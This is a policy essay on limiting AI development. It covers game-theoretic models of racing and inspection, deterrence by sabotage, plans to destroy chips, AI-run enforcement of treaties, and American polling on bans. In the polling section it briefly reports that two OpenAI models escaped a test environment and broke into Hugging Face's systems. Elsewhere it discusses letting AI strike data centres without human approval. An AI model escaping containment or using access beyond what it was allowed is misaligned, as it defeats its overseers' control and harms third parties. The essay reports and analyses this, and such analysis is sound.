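In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n among n teams. Setting the gain equal to this cost of ε/n gives

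s = µ ÷ (e × n)

with a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions. A higher µ means more precautions, because differences in capability then matter more than cutting corners. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
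| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities raises the danger because teams can use it to judge when taking a risk would help them win. A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by dropping precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind must drop some of its own to stay ahead. A team without this information has less reason to drop precautions, because it would be taking that risk even when it could have won safely.

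This is only limited evidence against inspections, which give rivals this kind of information, because the teams in the model choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up or pause at any time, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Both firms risk a shared disaster whenever the more advanced one is above the threshold. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks away can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Inspections are therefore most useful when the parties can act on what they learn.

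### When cheating pays

Once an agreement exists, a party that follows its interests will comply if

value of compliance ≥ (1 − p) × value of successful defection + p × value of being caught

where p is the probability that others catch the defector in time to stop it. Suppose compliance is worth 10, successful defection 30 and being caught −20. Defection is then worth 30 − 50p on average, so p must be at least 0.4.

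Because p counts only violations caught in time to stop them, it depends on whether governments act as well as on whether inspectors notice. If inspectors would notice 80% of violations but governments would act on only half of those, p is exactly 0.4, which leaves no margin for error.

Suspicion raises the required p. Suppose a party sees a 20% chance that the other side is already cheating and will win, an outcome it values at −50. Compliance is then worth −2 instead of 10, and p must reach 0.64 if nothing else changes. Good inspections deter the inspected party from cheating and reassure the other party that it is not foolish to comply.

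Under an agreement that relies on inspections, both sides keep their chips and could restart the race overnight. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a defector would gain little advantage, because the other side could restart just as quickly once it detected the breach. If checks worked almost in real time, the defector might have only hours to do something decisive.

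### Fear as a substitute for inspection

A government may also comply because it fears the AI it would build by defecting. If successful defection carries some chance of a disaster valued at −100, the expected value of defecting falls, and the agreement can hold at a lower p.

| Chance of disaster | Value of successful defection | Required p |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 23.5 | 0.31 |
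| 10% | 17 | 0.19 |
| 15% | 10.5 | 0.02 |
| 20% | 4 | None |

If the chance of disaster is 20%, defection is worth less than compliance even if nobody is watching. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes this reasoning furthest. It argues that people who expect some country to defect imagine a leader who sees a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, whereas the true odds make building superintelligence close to suicide. The result also depends on how bad a leader thinks the disaster would be. If the leader values it at −1,000, a 2% chance would be enough to remove the need for inspections.

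Models differ on whether fear of catastrophe produces restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that low risk leads only to racing, intermediate risk can lead to either racing or restraint, and high risk leads only to restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also finds that pausing is in a state's own interest above a certain level of risk, but it describes another case in which both states expect ruin and race anyway, because each fears the other's victory more than ruin. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that a greater risk of catastrophe makes rational rivals deploy dangerous AI under a wider range of conditions.

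Much of this disagreement is probably about what a state thinks its restraint would achieve. Holding back prevents the disaster if the rival also stops, but if the rival will build the system regardless, the state only gives up the prize and the disaster may still happen. Fear of disaster therefore strengthens an agreement that each side already expects the other to keep, but it may not be enough to create one.

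Disagreement about the danger is a further problem. If one government puts the chance of disaster at 20% and the other at 2%, the first would comply without inspections, while the second would need a p of about 0.37. Inspections therefore have to be strong enough to deter the less worried government. But neither government can observe what the other believes, and one that planned to cheat would have a strong reason to exaggerate its fear.

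Governments' beliefs about the risk can also change. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo described a future in which alignment research has made real progress, a pro-AI president takes office, and American companies announce a safe path to superintelligence. If that news cut the perceived risk from 20% to 5%, the required p would rise from zero to 0.31. An agreement that relied mainly on fear would weaken just as safety research seemed to be succeeding, so inspections should be strong enough to work even when governments are only slightly afraid.

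### Breakout time

Detecting a violation helps only if enough time remains to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause and finds that cheating gets easier as chips accumulate. It also estimates how long cooperation could last. As the time to respond shrinks, the agreement needs more monitoring, until monitoring costs exceed what one of the countries gains from cooperating.

In the paper's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. The agreement can hold only while this catch-up time is at least 6.9 months, and it falls below that after 18.9 months. If both countries also carry out matched safety research that the other can verify, cooperation remains possible until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules it out from the start.

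Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. Compute grows fourfold a year in the example but between about 1.3-fold and twofold a year during most of Plan A's pause, which makes the comparison too pessimistic about the plan. The example also fixes the leader's breakout time at 12 months even though the leader's chips are accumulating too, which makes the comparison too optimistic. The payoffs are also assumptions, so the dates are not forecasts.

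Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a small covert project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the huge declared data centres to do it within months. On that view, the fastest breakout would begin at a site inspectors already know about, and watching such sites continuously would matter more than searching for another one percent of the world's chips.

### Outsiders and rising powers

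A state outside the agreement gets none of its benefits. If staying out of the race is worth 0 to that state instead of 10, the required p rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Members could offer the state benefits worth 15, which would lower the required p to 0.3. Plan A's offer includes data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth AI creates.

*If Anyone Builds It* puts more weight on threats. It argues that if the major powers all believed their survival depended on nobody building superintelligence, and were ready to use force, even a leader who disagreed would hesitate to test them. In the example, lowering the value of being caught from −20 to −100 would cut p, the chance of being caught needed to deter the outsider, from 0.6 to 0.23. But a threat of force is less credible against a state with nuclear weapons, and several of the most likely outsiders might have them.

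Members must also worry about how strong the others will become. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay that draws on the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, explains that rivals nearly always have some settlement both would prefer to war. But a state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it will keep its promises later, so its rival may choose to fight while it still can.

Plan A could give the United States this fear. In Forethought's critique of the plan, Tom Davidson notes that America has 80% of the world's compute before the deal and China has 8%. By 2040 the shares are 35% and 20%, so America's lead has shrunk from ten to one to less than two to one. China has also received the published American methods. If the deal then failed and the new chips survived, China would be far better placed to win a race than if nobody had signed.

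Uncertainty makes bargaining harder still. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* observes that outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images but can hardly tell what algorithms it is running, so rivals may disagree about who is stronger. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that adversaries might take extreme preventive action if they believed American AI could shift the balance of power, even if it never could. They suggest that the United States show its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten them. Such a promise would be more convincing if others could check it.

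### Deterrence by sabotage

Some analysts expect rivals to restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state seemed about to achieve dominance through AI, others would sabotage its project, beginning with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), argue that any race to superintelligence would provoke such sabotage. They want states to make the sabotage more predictable by discussing red lines, setting out steps of escalation and allowing inspections.

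Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues that a state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or rivals wreck it. Under the compliance condition, if being caught is worth the same 10 as complying, p must be 1, so the threat works only if sabotage is certain to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state determined to race would have to divert money into protecting its data centres, and that its refusal to back down would give others a clear warning. Both effects would give other states more time, but neither would necessarily persuade the racing state to stop.

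Sabotage is also unlikely to work reliably. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the vulnerable centrifuges. In the war games the essay describes, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but halted neither. To do more than delay a rival, an attacker would have to threaten targets beyond AI, with a much greater risk of war.

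The other main dispute is over where to draw the red line. Hendrycks would draw it at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. MIRI objects that a company can approach that point gradually, with no single step that clearly justifies an attack, and that very little time may remain once it gets there. The steady rise in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does with little supervision is an example of such a gradual approach. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give rivals months or years to act, and that vague red lines can work. For example, no country has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never specified exactly what would bring a nuclear response.

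The power grid is a favourable example because everyone notices a blackout. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, counts limited visibility among MAIM's weaknesses, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* treats it as the main one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. MAIM's supporters hope that threats will persuade rivals to admit inspectors, but without inspectors a state would not know when to carry out its threat.

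*Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects deterrence to be temporary in any case, because hardware and algorithms will keep improving. MIRI would set the threshold for sabotage much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large clusters, both of which outsiders can see. The threat of sabotage would then enforce a compute ceiling rather than serve as an alternative to one.

### Destroying the new chips

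Plan A arranges in advance for sabotage if the deal collapses. The United States and China would each destroy the AI data centres the other had built since signing, so that a new race would start from roughly the level of compute that existed when they signed. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

Kokotajlo suggests combining two methods. New chips could be made to stop working unless the rival government regularly supplied a code. The United States could also build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China in one such as Canada, so that the rival could seize them without attacking the owner's territory. The owner would probably destroy the chips before they were captured. Host countries would gain jobs and influence, though Kokotajlo expects difficult negotiations over who would be allowed to destroy what.

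Davidson doubts that governments could act fast enough, since a cheat might already have disabled the switches or flown in troops to defend the sites. He worries more that they would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence discourages a country from attacking because it would lose its own cities in return, and a government would similarly be discouraged from destroying a cheat's chips because it would lose its own. The losses would also have to include factories and robots, because otherwise the cheat could quickly rebuild. By the 2030s, factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy.

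Kokotajlo replies that destroying data centres should be very costly, so that no government does it over a tariff. A government that was frightened enough would still do it, and one that refused would probably have judged the danger to be modest. This is a good answer to the fear of casual misuse, but it does not deal with delay, because a cabinet could need a week to decide whether the danger was real and have only two days. Davidson suggests a possible remedy, which is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would remove the delay, but a false alarm could then cause an economic catastrophe.

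False alarms are more likely here than with missiles. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a nuclear launch, while the warning of an intelligence explosion might come from a panel of experts who disagree. A country might also trigger the destruction deliberately. For example, China could gain by destroying both sides' data centres if its economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did.

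### What happens if a slowdown fails

A failed agreement could leave the world in more danger than no agreement if governments did not destroy the new chips. Davidson compares this compute overhang to dry tinder. He estimates that Plan A would let the world's compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On these figures, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Cheats could also start using every published algorithm that regulators had banned, and many more companies and countries would have enough chips to try.

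How much this matters depends on how dangerous the original path was. If extinction was already 99% likely, extra speed can add little to the risk. If a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk was only 10%, the overhang could cause the event the agreement was meant to prevent.

One reply is that safety knowledge accumulates during a slowdown too, so a new race would start with better methods. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, one year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been, and three years cut it to less than 5%. That rate of learning comes from a judgement about how much a one-year pause would help. The model also assumes that the danger of building a stronger system depends on how far capability rises and not on how quickly, whereas Davidson is concerned about the speed itself.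 Better methods help only if developers stop to use them, and a government trying to win within two weeks would be reluctant to wait for tests.

Davidson would reverse Plan A's priorities by freezing the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. He is unsure which approach is safer, but argues for starting with his because governments could add chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but still prefers the original, partly because new designs may break existing safety methods and because plentiful compute lets developers choose systems that are easier to understand, even if they are ten times less efficient. *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that a version based on limiting compute might be easier to enforce. Davidson's argument is stronger for the early years, when nobody would yet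 know whether the inspections and the threat of destruction worked.

### The danger of going too slowly

A freeze on chips and tight limits on algorithms could delay superintelligence for much longer than Plan A intends. Plan A opposes such a long delay, mainly because it expects any agreement to break down eventually. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years, 36% of lasting twenty and 8% of lasting fifty.

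*Introducing Plan A* adds other reasons to limit the delay. Covert projects become more dangerous over time, and holding back the technology that helps them could require authoritarian controls or slower economic growth. Delay would also leave the world exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that advanced AI might reduce. Alexander concludes that the delay should last decades at most. Under Plan A, governments could also adjust the speed of the legal projects to keep them ahead of any hidden one.

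The conclusion is sensitive to the yearly chance of collapse. At 1% instead of 5%, an agreement would have a 61% chance of lasting fifty years, and patience would look much wiser. Agreements may also become more stable over time as inspectors gain experience and governments get used to the rules. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the world has gone eighty years since the atomic bomb without a large nuclear war, and that eighty years without superintelligence might be enough. *Plan A* is right that a pause needs a purpose and a research programme. But a target date would give companies something to lobby for, and regulators who feared a collapse might accept a weak safety case to finish in time.

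### Whether AI could make an agreement permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI able to do any human task could run an institution that kept its original aims, such as a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, for millions of years. The argument for haste assumes instead that people will always maintain the agreement. Human institutions drift because their members die, forget and want other things. An AI institution could store its rules in many places and correct copying errors automatically. In a new situation, it could consult a fresh copy of the original system or take the majority view of many copies. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could watch everyone else closely enough to prevent a challenge.

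The essay is about what would be feasible and does not predict that anyone will do it. It also assumes that developers have learned to make AI pursue the intended goals.

*Freeing Thucydides* applies a similar idea to rival states. Citizens can trust contracts because the state punishes those who break them, but great powers have never had an enforcer they all trusted. AI systems that controlled weapons and followed a fixed set of rules might fill that role. They could inspect each other's weights or jointly train a successor to hold the power. Leaders would need to trust the AI only enough to prefer the settlement to war or defeat. Small agreements could then grow into comprehensive ones.

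AI could not enforce an agreement at the beginning, when the agreement is most fragile, because no AI would yet be trustworthy enough. A halt like MIRI's would also prevent anyone from building such an enforcer. Plan A could allow one, because the enforcer described in *AGI and Lock-in* requires roughly human-level AI, not superintelligence. Plan A's handover around 2040, which gives AI systems final authority over nuclear weapons, is a step in this direction.

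A permanent agreement would be a disaster if its terms were bad. The terms would reflect who held power when it was made, and *Freeing Thucydides* warns that if the AI systems were loyal to a few leaders, those leaders could take everything from everyone else and keep it. Even a well-meant rule could do great harm. A ban on AI above some level might outlast the danger that justified it, and an institution determined never to change its values might suppress philosophy or science showing that those values were wrong.

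*AGI and Lock-in* allows for a less rigid arrangement, in which an institution resists every pressure except the decisions of certain people. An AI enforcer could then protect the procedure for changing a limit, and those people could still revise the limit itself. The most important clause in the agreement would be the one that names them. If it named only the presidents of the United States and China, the enforcer would protect their control over everyone else's future as reliably as it protected the limit.

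## Public opinion, politics and the case against limits

A limit on AI would have to survive elections, lobbying and changes of leader, which game theory leaves out when it treats a government as one player with settled preferences. Its survival would therefore depend heavily on what kind of limit people want, and whether they would still want it after giving something up for it. Nearly all the polling comes from the United States.

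### How much the question matters

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In February 2026, 63% said so and only 2% said it was moving too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said too fast and 8% too slow in a poll of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Between the two polls, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Opinion about the pace of AI hardly moved, although the polls' answer choices differed slightly, which could hide a small change.

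In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, offered three policies two at a time: a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe; mandatory standards, with guardrails against extreme risks such as biological weapons; and no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal. In September, the firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters only whether they supported the Sanders–Casar proposal, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

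| Choice offered to American likely voters | For the ban | Against it, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence: support or oppose | 68% | 25% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |

Two-thirds of the support for a temporary ban disappeared when voters could choose standards instead. The advocacy group Public Citizen's memo *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) hides this difference by treating "aggressive regulation or prohibition" as one category. The Data for Progress question also combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the 68% figure does not separate support for one from support for the other.

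Academic surveys can blur the same distinctions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for "banning advanced AI technologies" by averaging agreement with bans on smarter-than-human AI, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient robots. The data-centre ban is close to a compute ceiling, but a person could easily support one of these bans and reject the others.

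Polls find the most support for limits when they ask people to agree or disagree with a statement. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Some people will agree with almost any reasonable statement, so the true figure is probably lower. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults that autumn, also found that most opposed developing human-level AI until someone proves it safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such limits.

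None of these results concerns a ban on AI that builds better AI. Polls about superintelligence are a poor substitute, because a voter might oppose superintelligence and still want AI to help with research.

### When China enters the question

An undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, asked the same people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for policies that limit rapid development fell from 66% to 50%, and support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%. The shift may fade, as the effects of AI persuasion mostly did in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but opponents of an actual limit would keep repeating the argument about China. The same poll found that 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI, which is a bigger problem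 for a treaty than for a domestic law.

More recent polls suggest that the argument for staying ahead of China does not win a majority. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025 eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters Change Research surveyed in April 2026 wanted stricter rules even if that meant giving up the lead to China. An earlier survey by the same firm found majority support for keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress, so voters want both safety and the lead but choose safety when they can't have both.

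How important Americans say it is to lead in AI depends on the scale a survey uses. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated its importance at six or more out of ten. In June 2026, 43% of the 3,488 adults in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) called it extremely or very important, and another 34% called it somewhat important. In the same survey, 12% thought the United States was ahead and 36% thought China was. Many voters who hear politicians warn about losing the lead therefore think the United States has already lost it.

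These questions cover losses to the country but not whether respondents would accept personal ones, such as a longer wait for a new cancer treatment, a smaller pension or a worse AI assistant at work. Personal losses like these would test public support for a long halt.

### What little is known about Chinese opinion

Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents consider AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. But the article warns that optimism and fear can look the same in a population that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s.

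*How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, in which 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. Students at China's two most prestigious universities don't represent the whole country, and people who expect AI to be beneficial may still want limits on it. Published surveys on AI are rare in China, and there seems to be no representative polling there on a pause or a ban.

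### What the signers want

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signers, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want the prohibition to last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and strong public support for doing so. The statement gives no measure for either condition. Public support would be hard to establish by polling, because the share choosing a ban varied from 21% to 63% within a single poll.

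The AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter that prompted IFP's proposals, ask for much less. They want the means to slow automated AI research if necessary, but do not ask any company to slow down now. The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Signers include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause". An employee could sign the letter and still oppose both a ceiling and the Sanders–Casar Act.

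Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that in September, on the day Sanders and Casar presented their bill, technology chief executives urged the United Nations to act. The UN could host negotiations or set up an expert body, but it could not impose a limit on the two leading powers, the United States and China. General Assembly resolutions do not bind members, and either country can veto a binding resolution in the Security Council.

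### Governments and bills in December 2026

President Donald Trump opposes slowing AI because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). His administration has nonetheless restricted particular models. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures affected who could use finished models, but placed no ceiling on training and did not stop either company from using AI in its own research.

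No federal ban on superintelligence or self-improving AI had become law by early December. In September, it was unclear how much support Sanders' proposal would receive, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that congressional progressives want Democratic presidential candidates to make it a priority. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs, alongside the narrower ban that Casar plans. California's bills are at the start of the legislative process.

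The Chinese government has acknowledged the danger without committing to a limit. It signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects further warnings, including one about AI "replacing and causing the extinction of humankind". In February 2026, the state-owned newspaper China Daily published *Superintelligence development*, an interview with the AI researcher Zeng Yi subtitled "Better slow than sorry".

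State media would be unlikely to publish such an interview if caution were politically unacceptable, but it is weak evidence of what Beijing would sign. The government also promotes rapid adoption, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to have AI agents and intelligent devices in use across most of the economy by 2027. In December 2026 it remained unclear whether Beijing would accept a ceiling on training, and on what terms.

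### The cost of waiting

About 60 million people die every year. If better AI could prevent one in a hundred of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 600,000 preventable deaths. If AI also raised annual growth from 2% to 4%, a ten-year delay would leave the economy about 18% smaller than it could have been, with the worst effects in countries that cannot yet afford good hospitals and schools. Nobody would see the missing treatments or jobs, so a government could easily underestimate them.

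Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, supports what he calls capability restraint but takes this drawback seriously. He discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that, for people alive today, a delay of more than a few years is rarely worthwhile. On this argument, if safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen life, waiting makes sense only while each year reduces the danger from AI by more than a person's chance of dying that year. This holds even if the danger starts at 99%, because the benefit of waiting depends on how fast the danger falls.

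Carlsmith puts the average person's yearly chance of death at 0.75%, and assumes civilisation faces a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. The table applies these two thresholds to illustrative risks, on the generous assumption that safe superintelligence would remove all the other dangers at once.

| Risk from AI now | Yearly fall in that risk | Worthwhile delay for people alive today | Worthwhile delay for civilisation |
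|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | By half | 4 years | 7 years |
| 20% | By a tenth | 10 years | 29 years |
| 2% | By half | 1 year | 4 years |
| 2% | By a tenth | None | 7 years |

Carlsmith concludes that several years of delay would probably be worthwhile if governments could start and stop it rationally, especially if future generations count. He criticises supporters of delay who would stop AI over a risk of 1% or less, or who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety. The calculation is a strong argument against a permanent ban but gives little support for opposing all pauses.

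### Control, competition and the national lead

A government that can license AI research can also decide who does it, and an official with the power to stop a dangerous model could use that power to punish a critic or help a friend. This is the domestic version of the objection that a treaty would help authoritarian governments. Nolan describes the American government's recent restrictions as having few rules and little transparency. Carlsmith thinks some forms of restraint could do more harm than good, mainly because they could concentrate power in this way or give up ground to authoritarian states.

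Limits could also protect the companies already ahead. A safety case that costs $10 million is 1% of a $1 billion research budget but could be more than a start-up has raised. A ceiling that exempts existing models would leave their owners with products no newcomer could legally match. Nvidia and other large technology firms urged policymakers in July not to ban open-source models, which compete with the leading companies' paid services. Axios reports a related suspicion that talk of doom is hype for the industry. Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small firms by applying rules only above a certain size, as SB 27 does, but they cannot easily prevent a freeze from preserving the leaders' position.

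For many politicians, the decisive objection to limits is that their country could lose its lead. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies continued, the United States could lose military and economic power without making the world any safer. A version of this argument published in The Washington Times presents young Americans' hostility to AI as a gift to China. It also cites Brookings Institution figures showing that private employment rises by 4% to 5% over five to six years in counties that host their first large data centres.

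Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the idea of a race may rest on misconceptions about China's priorities, and that some of its promoters want government contracts or looser regulation. This weakens the race argument, but promoters with a financial motive can still be right about the danger.

Carlsmith offers a better answer with an example. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if one country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush should do the same. But if the rival is waiting, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%. Assuming that China will race whatever happens could therefore cause the race. Carlsmith concedes that the example fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, since it would rush regardless.

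### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

The case for urgent limits is much weaker if no sudden acceleration is coming. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They take automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. In their view, AI's effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They point to a widening gap between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence.

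Resilience, such as a hospital's ability to keep working through a cyberattack, improves safety whichever country built the attacking model and whether or not a treaty holds. It requires no agreement with China and no judgement about how much compute is dangerous. It would be far less useful against a system that people could no longer control, or if AI progressed faster than institutions could adapt. Measurements of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic make the possibility of such rapid progress harder to dismiss than it was a year ago, but they do not settle whether it will happen.

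This view also weakens the argument that limits would deprive people of cures. If hospitals, regulators and companies take years to make use of each new ability, a pause in developing more advanced models would delay fewer benefits, because existing models would still have years of unused potential. Opponents of limits who assume slow adoption when estimating the danger must also assume it when estimating the benefits.

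### Whether support would last

Broad support for slowing AI has failed to produce a pause before. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a survey in which about 60% of respondents agreed, but no leading company stopped. Governments instead held summits and founded AI safety institutes, which placed very little burden on companies.

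Signatures are also weak evidence of how people would behave under pressure, because an employee who signs "Pacing the Frontier" gives up no salary and promises no action. The names show that concern about automated research is common inside the companies, including among their leaders, so a government that wanted technical help with verification could probably find it. But the same people might not support a rule that reduced the value of their shares. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence because the company gave something up, although it chose the terms.

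Opinion seems firmest where people expect to bear the burdens of AI themselves. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of American adults opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points within months, while their wider views of AI stayed the same. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against the industry in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres that CNBC counted, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). But in the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for banning a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative came with safety rules and job protections.

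Most voters would not notice any loss at first from a limit on future models. A rule that took away tools they already use would be much harder to sustain, and Barnett expects restraint to seem a greater sacrifice over time as people come to depend on AI. He therefore favours letting people keep using existing systems. Job losses could increase support for limits. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 41% of employed Americans were worried about losing work or hours to AI. But that worry might not lead to support for a limit on training, because existing models could continue to replace workers under it.

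Party loyalty could change public opinion on AI limits. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, and 39% of all adults trusted neither party to handle it well. Many voters have yet to hear a clear position from leaders they trust. If one party championed a ban and the other campaigned against it, today's majority could split along party lines. A limit that depended on one party's support would then be at risk at every election.
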